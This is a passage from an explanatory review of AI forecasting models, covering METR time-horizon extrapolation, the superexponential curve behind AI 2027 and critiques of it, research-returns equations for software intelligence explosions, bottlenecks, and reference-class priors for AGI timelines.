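Timeline models often require an AI to succeed 80% of the time. The reanalysis gives two sets of dates for reaching that threshold, one for tasks of average difficulty for their length and one for tasks drawn at random from all those of a given length. The two agree at 50% success, but at 80% the horizon for random tasks is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

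| Curve | One month, average task | One month, random task | 125 years, average task | 125 years, random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2029 | October 2030 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

Kwa objected to the size of this effect. For the newest AI in the original version of the analysis, he read off an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length together, which he considers closer to the random-task definition. The author of the reanalysis had described METR's method as measuring the average-task horizon, but withdrew that description. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian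 model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Kwa suspected that the 5-minute figure was so low because METR's staff only guessed the length of some tasks, and the reanalysis treated errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. If so, the random-task dates in the table are too late.

Even taken at face value, the definition of the horizon affects the forecast dates less than the choice of curve does. Changing the definition lowers the horizon 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings, which delays the linear dates by 20 months and the quadratic dates by 10 or 11 months, whatever the threshold. Changing from the quadratic curve to the linear one delays the date of a 125-year horizon by 34 months for average tasks and 44 months for random ones.

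### The growth curve behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast with a superexponential curve accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. One of their two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. Each put 10% on slower-than-exponential growth and the rest on exponential growth.

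In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the median doubling time, the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_n = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = \frac{4.5}{0.1}\,(1 - 0.9^n) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months however many doublings there are. Solving for the horizon after $t$ months gives

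$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58},$$

which becomes infinite at 45 months. Counting from March 2025, that is December 2028. The full model gets there sooner, because it also lets AI speed up research.

The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median for the needed horizon was 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. The table shows the wait in months for three of these values, assuming no AI help with research and 2,000 working hours per year.

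| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10.0 | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

Raising the requirement for a superhuman coder from six weeks to 1,200 years delays its forecast arrival by five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only one year if each doubling is shorter than the last. Lifland was unsure of the requirement by a factor of more than ten thousand. In the superexponential runs, most of that uncertainty disappears from the forecast dates because of the shape of the curve, without any new evidence about what a superhuman coder needs.

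### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model. It described what happened when a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. This is because, under the model's formula, the roughly 36 extra doublings add only eight months to a superexponential run with a 10-year requirement. With a constant doubling time, they would add over 13 years.

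The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It argued that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI should start further back on the same curve. This resolves the nanosecond example, but the required horizon still has a weak effect because of the curve's shape at the far end.

A sharper objection was that the April model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, without explaining the figure, while letting the initial doubling time vary from 2.5 to 9 months. The doublings would take 90 months in total at 5% and 30 months at 15%, so this was one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal also argued that the reasons given for superexponential growth would support any of the infinitely many curves that bend upwards.

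Lifland's May 2025 update let the percentage vary, which moved this method's median by only about a month. Faster and slower values can offset each other in a median. The same update also let superexponential growth begin at a later horizon in some runs, which moved the median by five months.

To show how much a curve's shape affects the forecast, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 points then in METR's time-horizon data. The first was the AI 2027 curve without AI help for research. In its best fit, the first doubling took 4.6 months and each later doubling was 8.4% shorter than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after about 55 months, before 2030. The second curve, which made the logarithm of the horizon a quadratic function of time, fitted the data about as well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Both curves are superexponential,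 so being certain that growth will be faster than exponential isn't enough to choose between the two forecasts.

titotal then sketched six curves that a forecaster could defend by choosing which data points to trust, but endorsed none of them. The curves put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that many lines fit the data. In August 2026, the group's forecasters still placed AC, an easier milestone than a superhuman coder, in the future, so the steepest curve has turned out to be wrong. The others would take longer to rule out.

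### Whether an AI could have an infinite horizon

If past data can't determine which curve is right, a theoretical argument might. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project set out its case for faster-than-exponential growth in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The main argument had appeared earlier in METR's paper on time horizons. If an AI could do every task human experts can do, with at least an 80% chance of success on each, its 80% horizon would be infinite because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially.

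Whether an AI can have an infinite horizon depends on what makes a task long. The AI Futures Project measures a task's length only by how long people take to do it, so an infinite horizon requires an AI to match people at everything people can do, which is a lower standard than being able to do anything. The group also gives the AI time and computation in proportion to the human time. Other people think of a long task as one with many steps or parts, and on that view some tasks will always be too difficult for any AI.

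The group considers three patterns for an AI with better long-term planning than any human. The AI's success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually drop below 80%, though only on extremely long tasks. The horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite, but huge, in the last. The group thinks the last case is substantially less likely but doesn't dismiss it.

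A thought experiment supports this. Speed up human programmers a hundredfold and give them the normal time for a task. If they can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt gives

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%,$$

which is above 80%. The weak points are independence and recognition. A programmer who misunderstands a year-long project may repeat the misunderstanding in every attempt, and for many large projects it is hard to tell whether the result is any good.

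The group's other argument is that the skills needed to extend the horizon change as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes. Workers use the latter skills repeatedly in a long project and carry them over to the next, so improving them should lengthen the horizon more quickly.

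titotal doubted both arguments. A thousand-year horizon would already mean an extraordinarily powerful AI, and titotal saw no reason for horizons to run on from there to infinity. METR scores an AI on its absolute success rate, and people also succeed less often at longer tasks. If an AI's success rate keeps falling in the same way, its horizon stays finite even if it beats people at every length. *Timelines Forecast* had in fact left open whether horizons would ever become infinite. On skills, titotal pointed out that AIs learn from examples, and examples and tutorials are much more plentiful for short tasks. An amateur can often finish a week's job by following instructions, while a year's job tends to need someone with years of experience. Later doublings might then be harder.

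The infinite-horizon argument is fairly strong about the end of the curve, if one accepts the human-based definition and expects AI to surpass people at everything, but it gives much less guidance about the path there. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and turn upwards only just before AI reached that level. The group accepts that this is conceivable, but its best guess is that the bend will show earlier. Lifland's intuition from his own coding is that the bend becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, which are longer than METR can now measure. When he estimated the relative difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the group's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was as simple.

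The group now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more weight than its original 45%. It agrees with titotal that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence for superexponential growth, and it relies mainly on the conceptual arguments. The higher weight is therefore a change in the prior, which determines the forecast when the curves fit equally well.

### The effect on Kokotajlo's forecast

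In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested how much the choice of growth curve affected his own forecast. With his inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a median of 2029 for AC. When he changed only superexponential growth to a pure exponential, the median moved to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, in line with the pace since 2024, the median was 2030. Using the recent pace instead of the long-run pace therefore moved the median by four years, almost as much as the five years from removing superexponential growth.

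He was not sure he should have kept everything else the same. Someone who expects exponential growth probably has a different idea of what a very long horizon means, and may not require such a long one for AC. Cutting the required horizon tenfold removes 3.3 doublings, which brings AC forward by 13 months if each doubling takes four months.

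## How takeoff forecasts depend on the returns to AI research

Once AI does most of the research, forecasters can't rely only on extending past trends. Takeoff models use an equation from economics that relates progress to research effort. In the equation's simplest form, one ratio determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### The research equation

Let $A$ be the level of software, which doubles when developers find a way to get the same result from half the computation. Let $R$ be research effort. The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995, and in terms of growth rates it reads

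$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, and $\theta$ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra research effort raises the growth rate. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, because researchers duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much harder new ideas become to find as $A$ grows. At $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

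With a fixed research effort and $\beta = 1$, a company that doubles $A$ in one year needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. AI companies have so far avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips every year.

Automation adds another source of effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains the usual assumption. The amount of AI labour a company can run is its computation multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so when $A$ doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort rises in step with $A$, then $R = cA$ for some constant $c$, and the equation becomes

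$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

How the growth rate now changes with $A$ depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, which modellers usually write as $r = \lambda/\beta$. As $A$ increases, the growth rate rises if $r$ exceeds 1, stays constant if $r$ equals 1 (so growth is exponential), and falls if $r$ is below 1. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta(1-r)}$ times as long as the one before.

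With $\beta = 1$, and counting time in units of the first doubling:

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 |

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 3 years when $r = 1.2$, 5 when $r = 1$ and 10 when $r = 0.8$. Twenty take about 4, 10 and 50 years. These figures use $\beta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, but with $r = 1.2$ that implies that doubling the effort more than doubles progress, which economists usually rule out. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$ gives the same $r$ and avoids this problem, and ten doublings then take 6.3 times as long as the first, instead of 5.8 times. So $\beta$ affects how sharply growth speeds up, although $r$ alone determines whether it does.

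At $r = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 units, so in the equation $A$ becomes infinite on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally and treats it as a sign that something outside the model must intervene first. The paper also points out that the equation describes a workforce of AI researchers that grows in number but not in intelligence. It regards the result as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use AI labour to build more intelligent AI.

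### Estimating the ratio

Past data give a way to estimate $r$. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, this means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software, so

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort triples too, since staff numbers and computing capacity have both grown at roughly that pace. This puts $r$ at exactly 1.

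Other estimates of efficiency growth that they cite would give quite different values:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | $r$ if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining only, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3 times (pretraining only) | 1 |
| 3.5 times (all training methods) | 1.14 |
| 10 times (all training methods, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

Effort is no easier to measure. An estimate of the total depends on how the companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and they have published almost nothing about this. If effort only doubled each year, every value of $r$ in the table would be 58% higher.

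Even a precise historical estimate might not hold during takeoff. Jones wrote his model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Takeoff modellers apply it to research effort that could grow a thousandfold in a few years.

### Why a median takeoff length misleads

Suppose a forecaster expects the first doubling to take six months and thinks superintelligence is twenty doublings away. With $\beta = 1$, takeoff lasts 3.6 years if $r$ is 1.2 and 50 years if it is 0.8. If the forecaster considers only these two values, lowering the probability of the higher one from 55% to 45% raises the median takeoff length from 3.6 years to 50.

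These two forecasters disagree only slightly, but their medians are more than 46 years apart. Their probabilities of a takeoff within five years, 55% and 45%, are a much better measure of the disagreement. A smooth distribution for $r$ would put some probability between the two outcomes, but if it has plenty of probability on both sides of 1, a small shift can still move the median a long way. A takeoff forecast is therefore more informative as a list of probabilities, such as the chances that takeoff lasts under one, three and ten years.

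### What each model puts at the centre

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) is the takeoff model closest to the equation above. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress from better software, without more chips. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate mainly on the trend in software efficiency, meaning how quickly developers have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance. They then raise the estimate because better software also makes AI more capable with the same computation, and convert everything into an equivalent number of parallel workers.

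The AI Futures Model focuses on research taste, meaning how much a researcher learns from each experiment. The AI Futures Project reasons that once AI writes all the code, a company can prepare many more experiments than its chips can run, so further improvements in coding matter less and less and progress depends on taste. The model combines three quantities: how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much harder ideas become to find. The AI Futures Project thinks taste is a more natural unit than parallel workers because it expects better judgement to be the main cause of any intelligence explosion.

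With Lifland's inputs, each doubling of AI's uplift to research took 20% longer than the one before in the median case of the December 2025 version. Doublings became shorter in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, they shortened at least as fast as in the takeoff model behind AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first in the median case, but only 3.2 times as long at the AI 2027 rate.

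These percentages count only improvements in taste. The full model also includes growth in computation, which continues after AC and makes very slow takeoffs less likely than the simple equation implies. Again with Lifland's inputs, the full model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. The median takeoff therefore lasts more than three years, although the first year has more probability than the next two combined. Lifland then raised both probabilities based on judgement.

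Runs of this model with strong feedback also tend to have early dates. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had feedback stronger than the median case in AI 2027, about twice the share among all runs. One reason is that some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation is right, because if AC comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computation by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

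In *GATE*, takeoff depends on the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation, and on how much computation AI's earnings pay for. This reinvestment can continue even if software research runs into diminishing returns, but chip factories and data centres take longer to build than software. The AI Futures Project says that neither *GATE* nor Davidson's Full Takeoff Model claims to handle the period after full automation well.

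Because the models focus on different quantities, a measurement that changes one may not affect another. In August 2026, Lifland raised two of his inputs for research taste after early results from a P-Zero Research evaluation suggested that AI taste was improving faster than he had thought. Those results would not have changed Davidson and Houlden's efficiency trend.

### The time it takes to train a new model

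The simple equation assumes that better software helps research immediately. In practice, a company often has to train a new model before a better algorithm makes its AI researchers more capable. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out this delay. The revised version simulates the leading company's training run, which lowers the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs and makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower overall.

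*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more general result about the same delay. It calls the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum above zero, each new AI can still be a bigger improvement than the last, but only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

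An example with $r = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$ shows the effect of a lower limit on doubling time. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months, and that retraining and testing prevent any doubling from taking less than four. Growth becomes exponential from the fourth doubling on, when the limit starts to apply, although the returns to research would otherwise keep shortening the doubling time. Ten doublings then take 44 months instead of 35, and twenty take 84 months instead of 43.

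Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, respond to worries about training delays by arguing that more efficient software also speeds up experiments and training runs. A company that doubles its efficiency can train an equally capable model in half the time, or spend the same time training a more capable one. It can't do both with the same gain, so the time between model generations depends partly on which the company chooses. Some steps, such as safety testing, may not get faster at all.

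The same Forethought paper objects to making growth depend on a power of $A$, because any faster-than-exponential growth then leads to an infinite $A$ on a definite date. If instead $\dot A = A \log A$, $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The paper acknowledges that only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way, and that ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of that range.

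### Bottlenecks

The condition $r > 1$ depends on research effort rising in step with $A$. Suppose instead that research needs AI labour and computation for experiments in equal measure, so that

$$R = L^{0.5}E^{0.5}.$$

If better software doubles the labour $L$ while the supply of experiments $E$ stays fixed, research effort rises by only 41%. Growth then speeds up only if $r$ exceeds 2. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, the effect of extra labour shrinks further as labour becomes plentiful.

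The reply from Eth and Davidson applies here too. If doubling software efficiency halves the computation each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so $E$ doubles along with $L$ and the condition returns to $r > 1$. This assumes that experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the latest training runs, experiments grow with those runs and use up the computation saved. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Two of them tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but they report that the results were inconclusive.

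Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for acceleration to stop. Suppose a system has two necessary parts that at first use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts total computation from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. However much AI improves that part, the overall gain can't exceed a factor of 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. They expect such spurts because AI helps most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as developing new model architectures.

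Training computation could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithms improved efficiency more for large models than for small ones. If so, some of what modellers count as software progress depended on the growth of training runs, and it might fade if AI researchers had a fixed supply of chips. They also suggest, more optimistically, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. In that case, researchers might look for a different kind of improvement if computation stopped growing.

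Some researchers expect data to run short before computation. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson predicts that companies will buy or generate whatever data they need: "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, objects that AI research consists of many separate skills, such as designing experiments and coordinating parallel projects, and that each takes real experience to learn. On his view, AI needs the scarce data to become a good researcher, so it can't rely on its own research to remove the shortage. Davidson's prediction is more plausible for skills where AI can check its own practice work, as it can with much coding, than for those where results take months to judge.

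In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed also doubts that automating coding and AI research, where companies have concentrated, would quickly lead to superintelligence in every domain. The model of Cunningham and colleagues allows for this possibility because it separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy uses. Only the narrow ones appear in its condition for accelerating software. If the final milestone of a takeoff forecast covers nearly all cognitive work, AI research could accelerate for some time without bringing that milestone much closer. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might spill over into broad capabilities, for example if AI researchers looking for better benchmark scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

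The exponent $\lambda$ is also in dispute. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares experiments on groups of AI agents with the assumptions in models that predict an explosion. He finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with solving harder problems, and that the gains may level off. In the research equation this means a low $\lambda$, and halving $\lambda$ halves $r$. Naam says he would like more experiments and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. The existing experiments also test today's AI systems, while a company in takeoff could use some of its research to make each agent more capable instead of running more of them.

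### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

AI already does part of the research at AI companies, so forecasters can try to estimate the strength of the feedback before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that research effort rises in step with $A$ and use two separate links. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress then keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or chips, if

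$$s = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage change in capability from a 1% gain in software efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage change in research effort from a 1% gain in capability. When the product of these two elasticities is 1, the condition reduces to the familiar $r > 1$.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the score. If $r$ is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep growth from slowing, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

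The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$ per point, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. On their figures, $s$ is about 0.6.

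This figure is probably too high. Besides the doubts about the staff survey, the fourfold uplift applies only to human labor, and research also depends on chips, which AI assistance doesn't multiply.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be 18% with the lowest value of $r$ in the earlier table and about 7% with the highest, which would mean that AI companies had already crossed it. With the highest value, though, research effort has probably been growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

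Two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. In a note published by METR (2026), they write that they find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.7 times. Different views of uplift could explain much of that gap. If Cunningham and colleagues' calculation used the uplift of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported in a METR survey, instead of Anthropic's fourfold figure, the loop would have to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

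Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The main reply is METR's later report on Anthropic, which put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an overview of the dispute, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. But METR's conclusions rely on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index and on data that outsiders can't check.

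Even if METR is right, faster progress does not show that $s$ exceeds 1. When the loop is weaker than that, each gain in software produces a further gain $s$ times as large, then another $s^2$ times as large, and so on. The total is

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If the other inputs to research keep growing steadily, a loop with $s = 0.6$ eventually makes software progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and then the pace levels off. A company's progress could therefore double in speed while the loop is still below the threshold. To show that the loop sustains itself, the pace would have to keep rising while staff and computation grow at a constant or falling rate.

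According to the same overview, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further unit of AI progress has needed more research spending than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This shows that $\beta$ is above zero, which nearly everyone in the dispute accepts. A positive $\beta$ makes an explosion less likely, but growth can still accelerate if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

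Whether the loop will strengthen further depends partly on how many easy improvements remain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance its own field as abruptly as it advanced mathematics, by working persistently through a large stock of low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses the same metaphor, treating an AI agent as a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, progress jumps when it arrives and slows once those branches are bare. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model would have to reach higher branches fast enough to make up for the fruit already picked. There is some evidence that newer models do reach higher. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the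 company's 2025 models.

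## Using past events that are only partly similar

All the models described so far start from a claim about how AI progress works. A forecaster who trusts none of those claims can instead ask how often similar events have happened. The similar past cases are called a *reference class*, and the share of them with a given outcome is the starting probability. If 40 of the last 100 new rockets failed on their first flight, an insurer can start from a 40% chance of failure for a rocket that has never flown.

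The same rocket also belongs to other classes. Suppose one in eight of its maker's earlier designs failed on their first launch, as did two in three rockets with its type of engine. The insurer could then justify a failure probability of 13%, 40% or 67%, depending on the class it used. Cases in a narrower class are more like the rocket, but there are fewer of them, and no rule determines the right trade-off. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is severe for AGI, because no candidate class contains a case that closely resembles AI taking over its own development.

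### A probability from years without success

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the chance of AGI from little more than how long people have been trying to build it. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task people can do. In the simplest version of his model, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $q$.

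The forecaster first chooses $p$, the chance of success in the first year. The prior distribution for $q$ then has a density proportional to

$$(1-q)^{1/p-2},$$

which favours small values of $q$ and has mean $p$. A year without AGI has probability $1-q$, so by Bayes' rule each failed year multiplies the density by $1-q$. After $n$ failures the exponent is $n+1/p-2$. This is the original curve with $1/p$ replaced by $n+1/p$, so the chance of success next year is

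$$\frac{1}{n+1/p}.$$

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing in each year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+1/p+m-1}.$$

With $n=70$, which is about right for 2026 if the count starts in 1956, the formulas give:

| First-year chance $p$ | Chance next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
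| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12.3% |

The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of $q$ as equally likely at the start. It gives the founders of AI an even chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson called his priors semi-informative because he used some outside knowledge to choose a more sensible $p$.

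He drew that knowledge from reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious research field was openly trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. He settled on a central value of about 1/300 and a reasonable range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. Deriving these numbers from the classes took judgement, not least because histories of technology mostly record projects that succeeded.

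He started the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. The start date matters little when $p$ is small. Starting in 2000 instead would raise the ten-year chance from only 2.6% to 3.0% for $p=1/300$, but from 7.8% to about 12% for $p=1/50$.

The 70 failures are only weak evidence about which reference class is right. A prior with $p=1/300$ gave an 81% chance of no AGI by now, and a prior with $p=1/50$ gave 41%. A forecaster who began with even odds between the two should now favour the first by about two to one.

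In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable inputs gave 1% to 18%. Counting only calendar years as trials gives about 4% with his central $p$. He also counted trials in researcher-years and in computation, so a year in which either grew quickly counted for more. A companion post, *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

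The choice of what counts as a trial can affect the forecast more than $p$ does. If each calendar year is a trial, 70 failed years keep the chance of success in the next ten below 12.5%, however large $p$ is. Picking a more favourable reference class therefore can't justify a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. That forecast needs a different kind of trial or evidence from outside the method.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, objected that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, and that we can't learn anything useful about later trials from a probability for the first. This is a fair criticism if the first-trial probability $p$ is meant as a fact about 1956, but $p$ is easier to defend as a way of expressing how hard the problem looked in advance.

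Another commenter, on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggested that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead. Most people who follow AI would expect AGI well before mind reading. To justify that, they have to use evidence about how AI works and how much it has progressed, which the method deliberately leaves out.

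Davidson's calendar-year rule counts a year in which AI learned to do hours of programming as one failure to reach AGI, the same as a year in the 1970s. With $p=1/300$, the rule lowered the annual chance of AGI from 1 in 365 in 2021 to 1 in 370 in 2026. Over about the same period, according to Sarma and colleagues, expert forecasts moved from mid-century towards the near term, and prediction markets and compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s. Davidson's method is best suited to setting a forecaster's probability before they look at such evidence. It doesn't help set the inputs to a timeline model, such as how fast uplift doubles or what time horizon AC requires.

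### Growth modes in economic history

Takeoff models need a different kind of precedent, a case in which growth became much faster. The world economy has gone through at least one such change, the Industrial Revolution, and the spread of farming was probably another. The economist Robin Hanson treated these changes as a reference class in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which described two million years of world output as three exponential growth modes, hunting, farming and industry. Each mode made output a few hundred times larger and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

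The estimate depends heavily on how one reads the transition from farming to industry. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* put the current doubling time at about 15 years, roughly 60 times faster than under farming. His model also implied that the change to industry was still under way, and that the doubling time would eventually fall to six years, or 150 times faster than under farming. If the next growth mode brings another 60-fold speed-up from 15 years, output will double every three months, compared with every two weeks if it brings a 150-fold speed-up from six years.

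Three growth modes have only two transitions between them, so a forecaster can average the two speed-ups but can learn almost nothing about how much speed-ups vary. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson adds an earlier primate mode and so a third transition, but he admits that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are poor. The two better-known transitions also differ in kind. In his fitted model, farming replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution smoother.

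Some takeoff models use this record directly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI called *Modeling Transformative AI Risk*, assumes that if AI progress doesn't feed on itself strongly enough to explode, the economy switches to a new exponential mode. It takes the new growth rate from past transitions, which suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, and adjusts it for how hard it is to improve AI beyond human level. Hanson's modes inform only the assumed size of the jump if AI starts a new mode, not when AI could start one or whether the returns to AI research exceed the threshold for acceleration.

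### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to the record since 10,000 BCE instead of dividing it into modes. If $y$ is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, then apart from random shocks

$$\frac{\dot y}{y}=s\,y^{B}+\delta.$$
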